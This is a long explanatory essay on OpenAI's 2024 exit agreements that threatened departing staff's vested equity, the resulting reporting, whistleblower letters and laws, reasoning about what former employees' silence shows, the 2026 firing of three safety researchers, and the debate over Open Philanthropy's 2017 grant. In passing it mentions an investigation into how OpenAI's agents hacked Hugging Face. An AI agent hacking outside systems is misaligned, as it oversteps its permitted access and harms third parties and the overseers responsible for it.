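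Not everyone made this calculation. One person who had signed, commenting on the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, was pretty sure they had never considered that OpenAI could take back their equity or stop them selling it. They had since sold all of it to avoid a conflict of interest with the work of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They had also assumed that OpenAI couldn't really intend to sue people for reasonable or true remarks. People like this probably signed routinely, so it is hard to tell how many departing employees the threat silenced.

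### Kokotajlo's refusal and the two Vox reports

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the agreement because he read it as a lifelong ban on criticism. He said his units made up about 85% of his family's net worth. At that share, a family with $2 million in units would have roughly $350,000 in everything else, including any house.

Because he had not signed, he had made no promise to keep the exit terms secret, so Piper could report both his refusal and his belief that it had cost him his equity. The company could keep the terms secret only if every departing employee signed.

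OpenAI replied to Piper's first report that it had "never canceled any current or former employee’s vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked OpenAI whether that was right, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Kokotajlo's and OpenAI's accounts may both have been accurate. He had left by 18 April, so his 60 days would have ended by mid-June. When the first Vox report came out, OpenAI might not yet have cancelled any equity, but he had good reason to expect that it would.

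On 18 May, Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that OpenAI's exit papers should never have contained the provision about cancelling it. He said it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said his team had already been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and he invited any worried former employee to contact him. To accept, people who had promised to stay silent, and who still held equity, had to identify themselves to the chief executive.

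### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Piper's second report, on 22 May, compared this apology with the signatures on the documents. While he was general counsel, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the letter telling departing employees that they must sign a release to keep their units. The name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was on the General Release. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on its last page were his. Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know about the terms.

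Altman's signature alone doesn't establish that he knew about the cancellation clause. The clause is on page 51 of a long agreement, and chief executives often sign such documents on their lawyers' advice without reading every page. He was almost as likely to sign without knowing about the clause as he was if he knew. Signing does make him responsible for it, as he accepted.

The case against the company as a whole is much stronger. Its staff emailed people that their equity was at risk and described this as normal procedure. When one departing employee hired a lawyer, somebody at OpenAI replaced the threat to cancel his units with a threat to stop him selling them, which is hard to explain as an oversight in old paperwork. Vox could not find out who had authorised the change.

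Kwon told employees that the cancellation provision had been in place since 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and that the delay was his fault. Elsewhere, OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and started updating its documents in April. Yet exit papers dated 29 April still contained the old terms. If the February date is right, OpenAI kept using the language for about two months after it knew it was wrong.

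The release shows some signs of carelessness. It refers to OpenAI's "portfolio companies", as if OpenAI were an investment fund, sets penalties for breaking noncompetition obligations that it doesn't contain, and has two blank paragraphs. Somebody probably adapted another organisation's form. That could explain the lifetime ban on criticism, but not the cancellation clause, which someone wrote specifically for Aestas units.

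The affair also damaged trust among current staff. In an internal Slack message seen by CNBC, an employee who had just resigned asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop AGI responsibly when he had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening departing employees.

### The release of 23 May and its limits

On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo stating that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". CNBC reported that OpenAI would also stop enforcing clauses against disparaging the company or recruiting its staff, and would remove nondisparagement from its standard exit papers. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the memo as releasing a majority of past employees.

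This was a much better response than Altman's post, since OpenAI approached people itself instead of waiting for them to come forward. It still left gaps. The person who had sold their units reported receiving an informal email that released them from the nondisparagement and non-solicitation clauses, but not from the whole agreement, as some others were. OpenAI also told them that it "does not intend to enforce" those provisions in other documents, though that intention could change. Under the release, only a document signed by both sides could amend it, and it is not clear that an email from OpenAI qualifies. Still, OpenAI would have struggled to sue somebody for relying on a written assurance it had given to hundreds of people and confirmed to the press.

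OpenAI also made an exception for agreements in which the nondisparagement promise was mutual, meaning that the company had promised not to criticise the employee either. This is reasonable because the employee may want OpenAI to remain bound. But senior staff with their own lawyers were the most likely to have negotiated such agreements, and they often know the most about the company.

The memo did not mention tender offers, so people who still held units did not know whether OpenAI would let them sell. In late May one former employee asked the company in writing whether it would ever exclude people from a sale, and he had received no reply by 11 June. OpenAI, which decided who was eligible, told CNBC that it had offered "all eligible current and former employees" the chance to sell at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure".

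In at least two tender offers, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million in units and former employees only $2 million. OpenAI aimed to hold one sale a year, so a former employee with $10 million in units would have needed five years to sell them all, and would have depended on the company's goodwill throughout. People who had gone to work for competitors could not join the official tender offers. OpenAI arranged separate sales for them, explaining that sellers in the same offer were legally entitled to information that it didn't want rivals to have.

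OpenAI changed these rules later in June. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that the company gave current and former staff the same limit, let people working for competitors take part, and said it would not enforce the clause that let it buy units back at fair market value. Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors wanted to buy. OpenAI did not say whether former staff could join its "donation rounds", in which employees gave equity to charity and received a tax benefit.

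That December OpenAI used the looser rules for a tender offer at $210 per unit, according to Fortune. In a later, larger sale, about 600 employees sold units and could each sell up to $30 million worth, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. In June 2026 OpenAI also filed confidentially to go public, although Calcalist relayed reports that it might delay the listing. Until it lists, holders of OpenAI equity still depend mainly on sales the company organises.

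### Would a court have enforced the agreements?

OpenAI withdrew the most criticised terms before any court had ruled on them, so the legal arguments rest on the wording and on general principles. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". She was comparing the threat with normal practice, and an unusual contract can still be valid.

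One argument against enforcing the exit agreements is that both sides of a contract must give something. Critics said that OpenAI gave nothing, because people had already earned the units it offered to let them keep. OpenAI could have answered that employees had accepted the units on the condition that they sign a release when they left.

The condition departing employees had accepted was a release of claims "up to and including" the day they left. A person who agrees to that expects to give up the right to sue over the past, and may be surprised to find a ban on speaking in the future. The words "acceptable to the Company" seem to let OpenAI choose the terms, but relying on them is probably the weakest part of its position, because on that reading it could have put anything in the release.

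The seven-day limit was another weakness, because federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider an agreement that individually waives age discrimination claims, and the General Release included such a waiver. Since 2022, California has also required nondisparagement clauses in many exit agreements to include a sentence preserving the right to discuss unlawful acts at work. OpenAI's release had no such sentence, although it did protect rights that the law does not let employees sign away. These defects might have invalidated parts of the agreement, but OpenAI had included a clause to keep the rest in force if that happened.

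OpenAI had a stronger case on tender offers, because the Aestas agreement openly let it choose who took part. Doug Brayley, a partner at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so. Other lawyers thought penalising people who joined competitors might break the Federal Trade Commission's new ban on noncompete agreements. A federal judge struck down that ban in August 2024, before it took effect.

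The person who had sold their units later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially if OpenAI read the nondisparagement clause strictly. Employees could not rely on this in the spring of 2024. Disputes went to private arbitration, where the two sides split the costs and the loser normally paid the winner's legal fees, so a former employee with a good case might still have preferred to say nothing.

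### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. According to CNBC (2024), four of them were anonymous OpenAI employees and seven had left the company. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, and a former DeepMind employee. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

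The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared were not yet covered by any law. They asked AI companies to commit to four things.

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements forbidding criticism over risks from AI, and would not retaliate by withholding vested equity.
2. They would create an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
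3. They would let current and former employees raise these concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already granted its own staff most of the first request. The fourth was the hardest for any company to accept, because a sincere employee could misjudge both the danger and whether the internal process had failed. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. This statement did not commit OpenAI to any of the four requests.

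Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* fairly complained that the signatories had given few details of what had alarmed them. They had a partial excuse. Release from a nondisparagement agreement allowed former employees to criticise OpenAI, but they were still bound by the confidentiality obligations they had accepted on joining, which made their criticisms harder to prove.

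In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers said that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving information to regulators.

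The first charge has some basis in the 2024 exit papers, in which staff gave up any money they might recover when an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The second charge is harder to support from those papers, because they expressly allowed people to give information to any state or federal agency. However, the complaint also covered other agreements. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. By the end of 2025, the SEC had not announced a case against the company over the agreements.

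### Whistleblower law for AI staff

California was the first state to pass a law aimed at the gap the signatories had described. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies that stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against them for reporting it. Employees do not have to show that the danger is illegal. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it how they are responding.

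SB 53's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something dangerous may not be covered. It also applies only to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. OpenAI's 2024 release already allowed staff to report to government agencies, so SB 53 would have left most of the release's ban on public criticism in place.

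Senator Chuck Grassley and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of the year. The bill would protect people across the industry who report dangers or violations of federal law involving AI, and it would bar companies from using employment contracts or arbitration clauses to make them waive those rights. Like SB 53, it covers reports to the authorities and within the company. Kokotajlo would still have had to refuse to sign an exit agreement to keep the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public.

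## What the silence of former staff could and could not show

The exit agreements also affected people who never signed one. Someone considering or recommending a job at OpenAI in 2023 could see that few of the hundreds of people who had left criticised the company in public, and it was natural to assume that they had little to criticise. After William Saunders resigned without explanation, one LessWrong reader suggested that there might be no leaks because there was nothing interesting to leak, and that Saunders had perhaps left over ordinary office politics.

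A more suspicious reader asked Saunders whether he had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and he answered "No comment". Another guessed from the repeated silence of former staff that they had signed a contract they could not mention, and Kelsey Piper's first report for Vox confirmed the guess. A LessWrong post of May 2024, *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, described the reasons for the resignations as unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI".

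### How much silence is worth

Silence is reassuring only if people would have spoken up had something been wrong. Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's safety culture is poor. If former staff are free to speak, there is a 20% chance that they all stay silent when the culture is poor, and a 90% chance when it is fine. Having heard no complaints, the outsider should now put the chance of a poor culture at:

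(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 18%

Now suppose that former staff have signed agreements that punish criticism. They will nearly always stay silent, with a probability of 90% if the culture is poor and 95% if it is fine. The same sum gives:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.45 ÷ 0.925 ≈ 49%

The likelihood ratio for silence is 0.22 when former staff are free to speak and 0.95 when they are not, so in the second case an outsider learns almost nothing from it. Before May 2024, most outsiders used the first ratio when they should have used the second. Someone who had heard rumours, and thought staff were equally likely to be free or bound, would have reached a probability of about 37%.

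Learning about the agreements should therefore have moved the outsider's estimate from 18% back to roughly 49%. This removes a false reassurance but gives no reason to go above the original 50%. OpenAI's decision to use such agreements may be separate evidence of a poor safety culture. If companies with a poor safety culture are twice as likely to use them, the estimate rises from 49% to about 65%. Someone who blames the contract on careless lawyers will choose a ratio closer to one and stay near 49%.

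### The canaries project

On 30 May 2024, a week after OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing most of them from the nondisparagement clause, a LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The name comes from the warrant canary, a sentence on a company's website stating that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrives, the company is not allowed to announce it, but it can delete the sentence, and readers can infer that one has arrived.

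The organisers compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, partly from data supplied by the AI Watch project, and invited comments or emails from anyone free of the obligations so that they could update that person's entry. As one commenter pointed out, this differs from a true warrant canary because nobody makes a statement in advance. If Bob and Joe say that OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous.

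The organisers estimated that over 500 people might have signed, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. A footnote to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* gives a total of seven people who had said the terms did not apply to them, but does not explain how the seven and the five overlap. It names four who had never been bound: Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, and Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, who had either not signed or never received the agreement.

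The organisers were most alarmed by where some former employees now worked. According to an early version of the post, at least 12 worked in AI policy and 6 in safety evaluations, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Its examples included Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute; Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute; and Charlotte Stix, head of governance at Apollo Research, an evaluation group. The organisers found it hard to see how people could evaluate or regulate AI companies while legally barred from criticising one of them.

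Four of the nine leaders named on the list then corrected it. Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the British institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had not signed. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, said OpenAI had recently released her. The organisers removed all four. Nine people are too few to correct an estimate of 500, but three of them had never signed, so the true number of signatories may be well below the size of the list.

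The small number of reported releases also misled the organisers, as silence had misled outsiders before, and they thought it likely that OpenAI had not written to everyone. Piper replied in the comments that she was confident OpenAI had released most people. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the memo later told her they were free, and many others had confirmed it since. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and received no email, apart from people whose nondisparagement promise was mutual. Most people who got the email had said nothing in public. If only 2% of those released announced it, to take another invented figure, a person's silence would be 98% likely if they had been released and certain if they had not, so it would be almost no evidence either way.

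Jacob Hilton, a former employee whom OpenAI had released, gave several reasons why former staff kept quiet. Some worried that OpenAI could still retaliate in other ways, some were taking time to decide what to say, and most either did not want to be associated with a controversy or did not want to criticise their old employer. One of his critics accepted this for ordinary staff but expected more of people in policy and evaluation jobs, arguing that an undisclosed duty to OpenAI should disqualify them. This distinction is reasonable because a government evaluator has more reason than an engineer to clear the matter up, so the evaluator's silence is stronger evidence of such a duty.

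### Released, but unable to mention it

One person who left OpenAI when it was still purely a nonprofit said they had stayed silent for a more awkward reason. OpenAI had emailed to release them from the nondisparagement and non-solicitation clauses. They wanted to say so publicly, but noticed that they had also promised never to reveal that the agreement existed, so even "OpenAI released me from my nondisparagement agreement" would have broken that promise. They waited until they had written to the human resources department and received permission.

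The problem seems to have been limited to early leavers. OpenAI told people who left after 2019 by email that it did "not intend to enforce the Agreement", which presumably covered the secrecy clause too. But Piper found that those who signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email, though OpenAI released them if they asked. The earliest employees, who had seen OpenAI before it took in outside investors, were therefore the least likely to know that they could talk about it.

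OpenAI had left people with mutual agreements out of the release. Piper wrote that they included Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders, and Hilton guessed much the same. The lack of public criticism from the group that left to found Anthropic was therefore poor evidence, both before and after May 2024, that they had been content with OpenAI.

### Did the clause affect evaluators?

Hilton also thought the organisers had exaggerated what the contract forbade. They had read its ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships as a ban on anything that might make the company less valuable, which would cover a good deal of regulation. He read it as a ban on stealing OpenAI's business relationships. On 1 June they added his objection to the post, saying they were not lawyers and were not confident he was wrong.

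The clause does not define interference, so it allows both interpretations. Hilton's is more natural, because a clause meant to protect the company's whole value would be unlikely to name particular relationships. As another commenter observed, the separate nondisparagement clause might still have covered an evaluation that made OpenAI look worse than its competitors.

Hilton also argued that people in evaluation and policy rarely need to disparage anyone. They already avoid attacking particular companies so as not to look partisan, and several of the jobs on the list required them to give up their equity in AI companies. He nevertheless thought it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have used the agreements so widely, and accepted that they did more damage when the signatory was more prominent. He wrote that their effect depended on how constrained each person felt, which outsiders had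 little way of knowing.

His critics replied that this uncertainty was the problem. Readers can allow for an evaluator's OpenAI equity, but not if she has also promised, in order to keep it, not to criticize the company and is forbidden to disclose that promise. Even if she truthfully said the promise never influenced her work, readers would still have reason to doubt her.

One commenter proposed a standard for deciding whether a particular person had breached the public's trust. The person must have held a position that required a judgement about OpenAI and said something bland. Evidence must then have emerged that they knew something bad and withheld it because of the nondisparagement clause, rather than ordinary confidentiality. The discussion produced no such case, so it gives no grounds for accusing any individual. But it is weak evidence about how often such breaches happened, because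 an outsider would find it very hard to establish what someone knew and why they withheld it.

### Confidentiality, informal power and neutrality

Barnes, the signatory who had sold all her equity, could not recall the fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought that if signing had influenced her at all, it was because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She still agreed that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a few trusted people, but she thought this was mainly due to three other causes.

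1. Confidentiality agreements already forbid criticism based on what someone saw inside a company. The nondisparagement clause makes a difference only when the criticism rests on public information.
2. Companies have informal power. They can become less keen to collaborate, enforce their confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic, fire the critic's friends or make their lives harder, or lie to other employees about the critic's conduct.
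3. Many people in the field want to be researchers and neutral experts rather than campaigners.

Barnes's account deserves weight because she had signed and had little to gain by playing down the clause. But her job at METR depends on AI companies' cooperation to test their models, so she would naturally notice their informal power more than someone who had left the industry. Kokotajlo, by contrast, took the clause seriously enough to risk most of his family's wealth to avoid it. People may also be poor judges of how strongly money influences them.

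If Barnes is right, OpenAI's release of former staff in May 2024 restored only part of the value of their silence as evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a released employee still stays silent 70% of the time when the culture is poor and 93% of the time when it is fine. Silence would then lower a 50% estimate that the culture is poor to about 43%, compared with 18% for people who are really free to speak. Jan Leike's public criticism in May 2024 fits her first point, since he complained about priorities and compute without describing any internal decision.

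She suggested one remedy, which she credited to Christiano. A company would mark certain public statements as open to challenge, and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions that everyone could see. She thought this would suit promises to stop development at a certain capability level until particular safeguards were ready. If staff trusted the anonymity, outsiders would have some reason to believe a promise that nobody had challenged.

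### Would a catastrophe have broken the silence?

Some people on LessWrong argued that a contract could never have silenced anyone who believed the world was in danger. One commenter wrote that anyone serious about the risk would accept the lawsuit and the lost money, and that someone as famous as Sutskever would find plenty of supporters. Another thought protecting one's wealth was pointless, because advanced AI would soon either kill everyone or make money irrelevant.

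There were good replies to this argument. Financial ruin makes it harder to do anything else useful, and some people hoped to donate their equity to AI safety work. Even if the argument is sound, it applies only to knowledge of extreme danger. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 10% chance that former staff had seen an imminent catastrophe, and that signatories would stay silent 30% of the time if they had and 95% of the time if they hadn't. Their silence would lower the 10% estimate to about 3%. It would hardly affect an estimate of whether OpenAI was neglecting its safety procedures, since few people would risk a lawsuit to complain about that.

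Kokotajlo's case supports this distinction. He was free to criticise OpenAI, but he reported no single alarming discovery. He told Vox that it "slowly became clear to many of us" that the company would not become more responsible as it approached AGI. Such worries are hard to prove, and someone who holds them may well decide that an article isn't worth a legal fight.

Commenters also suggested guaranteeing to pay the legal fees of safety staff who broke their agreements. The commenter who considered the idea most thoroughly warned that companies might respond by hiring fewer people who openly worried about AI risk.

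### What former staff said in 2025 and 2026

Sutskever's case shows that a polite exit can mislead. His May 2024 announcement spoke kindly of OpenAI, and one LessWrong commenter reasoned that he had either given in to pressure or was not very worried about the company's direction. Two years later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit about spending a year collecting evidence against Sam Altman for the board, which his farewell had not hinted at. The commenter may still have been partly right, because the evidence concerned Altman's honesty and Sutskever had regretted voting to dismiss him.

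In April 2025 twelve other former employees came forward without a subpoena, asking to file a brief supporting Musk's challenge to OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, added a three-page declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about Altman's knowledge of and involvement in the exit agreements. Markov's job at a competitor is a reason for caution, but the old agreement would have forbidden him to write anything of the kind. The judge declined to accept the brief, in part because it contained factual assertions.

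According to All Global News' *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Oppose For-Profit Transition*, the twelve included Hilton and Saunders, as well as Kokotajlo and Krueger, who had never been bound. Less than two weeks later, a group that also included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell published an open letter, "Not For Private Gain", which Fortune reported they had sent to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Both documents dealt with OpenAI's corporate structure, which people could criticise without revealing anything confidential.

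Twelve people are about 2% of the 500 on the canaries list, and the other 98% may agree with OpenAI, disagree, or not care. Witnesses gave more detailed accounts under oath. Rosie Campbell, one of the twelve, told the jury in Musk's case how her team had worked on the risks of AGI, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the team had been particularly concerned about "concentrations of power".

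By 2026 some current employees were speaking more openly than most former ones had in 2024. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. His colleague Mikita Balesni put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. A third, Jasmine Wang, signed a petition with 1,385 other people for the US government to control the pace of AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. OpenAI dismissed all three around the beginning of October 2026, and Mowshowitz (thezvi) then collected their remarks in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

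OpenAI said that the three fired employees had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. The three called the reasons a pretext. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company had told him in his exit call that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Two of the three had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, for which OpenAI had let the safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, pointed out that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

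OpenAI has not published the evidence for its accusation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified or an example of the informal power Barnes described. Her 2024 list included firing people and enforcing confidentiality more strictly against critics. The company also said it agreed with the recommendations the three had made in an open letter, including that it keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators.

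The three fired researchers publicly disputed OpenAI's account within days, whatever they had signed on leaving. Current staff are now the most likely to stay quiet. In their letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three feared that OpenAI's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Mowshowitz noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the firings. They may have seen the evidence and found it convincing, or they may be worried about their jobs, and they would probably be silent in either case.

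## The claim that the events proved critics of OpenAI right

The claim that the events proved OpenAI's critics right is about people's judgement as well as about OpenAI. Stephen Fowler posted a blunt version of it on LessWrong in May 2024, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, which set off a long dispute. The argument, stated a little more fully than he put it, has four steps.

1. A private company that could gain great profit and power will usually pursue them, even if it has promised to put safety first.
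2. OpenAI did so.
3. The people who funded, joined or recommended OpenAI should have seen this coming.
4. Their judgement about AI safety therefore deserves less trust now.

Fowler criticized the grant Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI in 2017. He wrote that anyone involved in recommending it "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making". He also wanted outsiders to review the past decisions of Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, and Paul Christiano, who advised it.

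The compute pledge and the exit agreements are good evidence for the second step. Commenters objected to the first step because OpenAI was a nonprofit when it took the money and did not restructure to raise capital until 2019. Fowler answered that the organisation's aim mattered more than its legal form, because any group trying to build AGI has a chance at enormous wealth or power and outsiders have few ways to hold it to its earlier promises. The board crisis partly supports his view, since the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman but could not prevent his return.

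The third step doesn't follow from the first two. One commenter mostly agreed with Fowler's premises but rejected his conclusion, because a company can be hard to influence and still worth trying to influence. The commenter thought the grant had probably done more harm than good but had looked like a great idea beforehand.

### The 2017 grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million in general support, in three equal yearly payments. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal. Under it, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and oversaw safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for more alignment research, more analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI would bring, and high-quality basic research.

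Open Philanthropy hoped to gain influence through this partnership. It wanted to be closely involved with a group that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed leading researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fit this description best. It expected the relationship to give safety research more legitimacy, improve career options for people who wanted to do that research, and keep Open Philanthropy able to respond as things changed.

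It also trusted OpenAI's leaders, whom it described as "highly value-aligned with us". It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible. By 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreements, although it said that future ones would not surprise it.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff also reviewed the announcement before Open Philanthropy published it.

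These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in choosing OpenAI and DeepMind as the groups to get close to, and at least two of those advisers worked at one of them. The advisers may still have been right, as both companies became leaders in AI. Their views on whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted are harder to accept at face value, since they were describing colleagues. Open Philanthropy disclosed the relationships, which let readers discount its judgement. A forum user who later questioned Karnofsky about conflicts of interest said that Open Philanthropy decided in the same year to stop publishing such disclosures as a general practice.

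Both Amodeis later became vice presidents at OpenAI. One LessWrong commenter compared this to companies that try to win over regulators by hiring their relatives. Another replied that each side was probably trying to influence the other, because a funder like Open Philanthropy would have wanted OpenAI to promote safety-minded staff.

The grant mattered more to OpenAI than either side of the debate tended to assume. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which puts its total spending near $32 million. The grant's yearly payment of $10 million would have covered almost a third of that. The whole grant was nearly as large as the $38 million Elon Musk gave in the early years. Fowler estimated that the same sum could have run, for roughly a decade, an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied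 the dangers of AI long before OpenAI existed. One commenter, however, thought Altman could have covered the amount himself, in which case the grant gave OpenAI little it would not have had anyway.

### Judging a bet by its result

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied to Fowler that the grant's purpose had been a partnership, and that "OAI is bad" was not enough to show that the grant was bad. He said that to justify distrusting everyone involved, Fowler would have to show that the grant was obviously a mistake given what people knew in 2017, and he thought Fowler hadn't come close to doing so.

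Economists call a judgement made on the information available beforehand *ex ante*, and one made with the result in hand *ex post*. The two can come apart, especially when someone takes a long shot on purpose, as Open Philanthropy said it was doing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $30 million grant has a one in four chance of preventing $400 million worth of harm, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is:

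0.25 × $400 million − $30 million = $70 million

The grant is well worth making even though it will fail three times out of four, so a failure is only weak evidence about the person who made it. If good grantmakers succeed with a quarter of their long shots and poor ones with a tenth, a good grantmaker's long shot has a 75% chance of failing and a poor one's has a 90% chance. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.2, so a failure would raise a 50% suspicion that someone is a poor grantmaker to only about 55%.

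Fowler's best answer is that a failed grant to an AI company may do damage instead of achieving nothing. If the same grant would do $150 million worth of harm whenever it failed, by lending the company credibility or speeding it up, the sum changes:

0.25 × $400 million − 0.75 × $150 million − $30 million = −$42.5 million

A bet can be bad even before anyone knows the result if failure would do enough harm. So the dispute depends on how much harm a careful person in 2017 should have expected if the grant failed. Fowler thought the grant had helped OpenAI to safety-wash its products, although he was unsure how much this had mattered. He also thought, from what he had seen at conferences and on job boards, that it had led people to work there, and that it might have brought AGI closer.

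An EA Forum thread had already discussed this in 2023. A supporter called the grant quite likely the best that Open Philanthropy had ever made, because it had made OpenAI easier to influence. Another comment said that if the grant had sped up the race to build AI by 0.001% and made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, that would be an amazingly good trade. The supporter thought the money had mattered little compared with the work of people with EA motives at OpenAI, who might have brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. The supporter still guessed that having them there was good on balance, and did not think the grant was responsible for most of them being there.

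That estimate is a personal guess, but if the staff did have so large an effect, the grant is harder to defend, because even a modest contribution to recruiting them could outweigh everything that happened on the board. One of Fowler's readers therefore asked why he was concentrating on the $30 million when many people's years of capabilities work were surely worth far more.

Shlegeris also pointed out that when the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, prediction markets gave him a real chance of staying out. He argued that if Altman had stayed out, critics would not now be calling the grant's effect on OpenAI's governance underwhelming. Fowler said this moved him slightly towards Shlegeris's position, though he thought Open Philanthropy should have known more than the average bettor. Luck played a part, but Altman might have started a less cautious company if he had stayed out, so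 his staying out would not clearly have been a success.

Other commenters argued over what should follow if the grant was a mistake. One wanted everyone who had promoted working with AI companies to retire, without blaming them for it. Another replied that if leaders lose their jobs whenever a bet fails, they will avoid good bets. Joe Collman added that this pressure applies only to bad grants, because hardly anyone notices the good ones a funder failed to make. Another suggestion was to judge leaders by how they had treated people who disagreed with them. A leader who had called the decision hard and then got it wrong would keep more trust than one who had told critics to go away.

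In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more fully at the end, when it would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. When forum users later asked how Karnofsky had used his board seat, one person replied that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but warned that it is difficult to show what any one director changed. Before the board crisis, Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant had made Open Philanthropy part of OpenAI's early decision-making at a crucial time. He thought it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI was a negative force, and said that it had set some important precedents.

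### Whether the inside game was badly played

Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, replied to Fowler that even if a board seat had been worth buying as a "ticket to play the inside game", the game "was played terribly". He also blamed Open Philanthropy for misleading people about OpenAI, because having an effective altruist on the board made the company look more public-spirited than it was.

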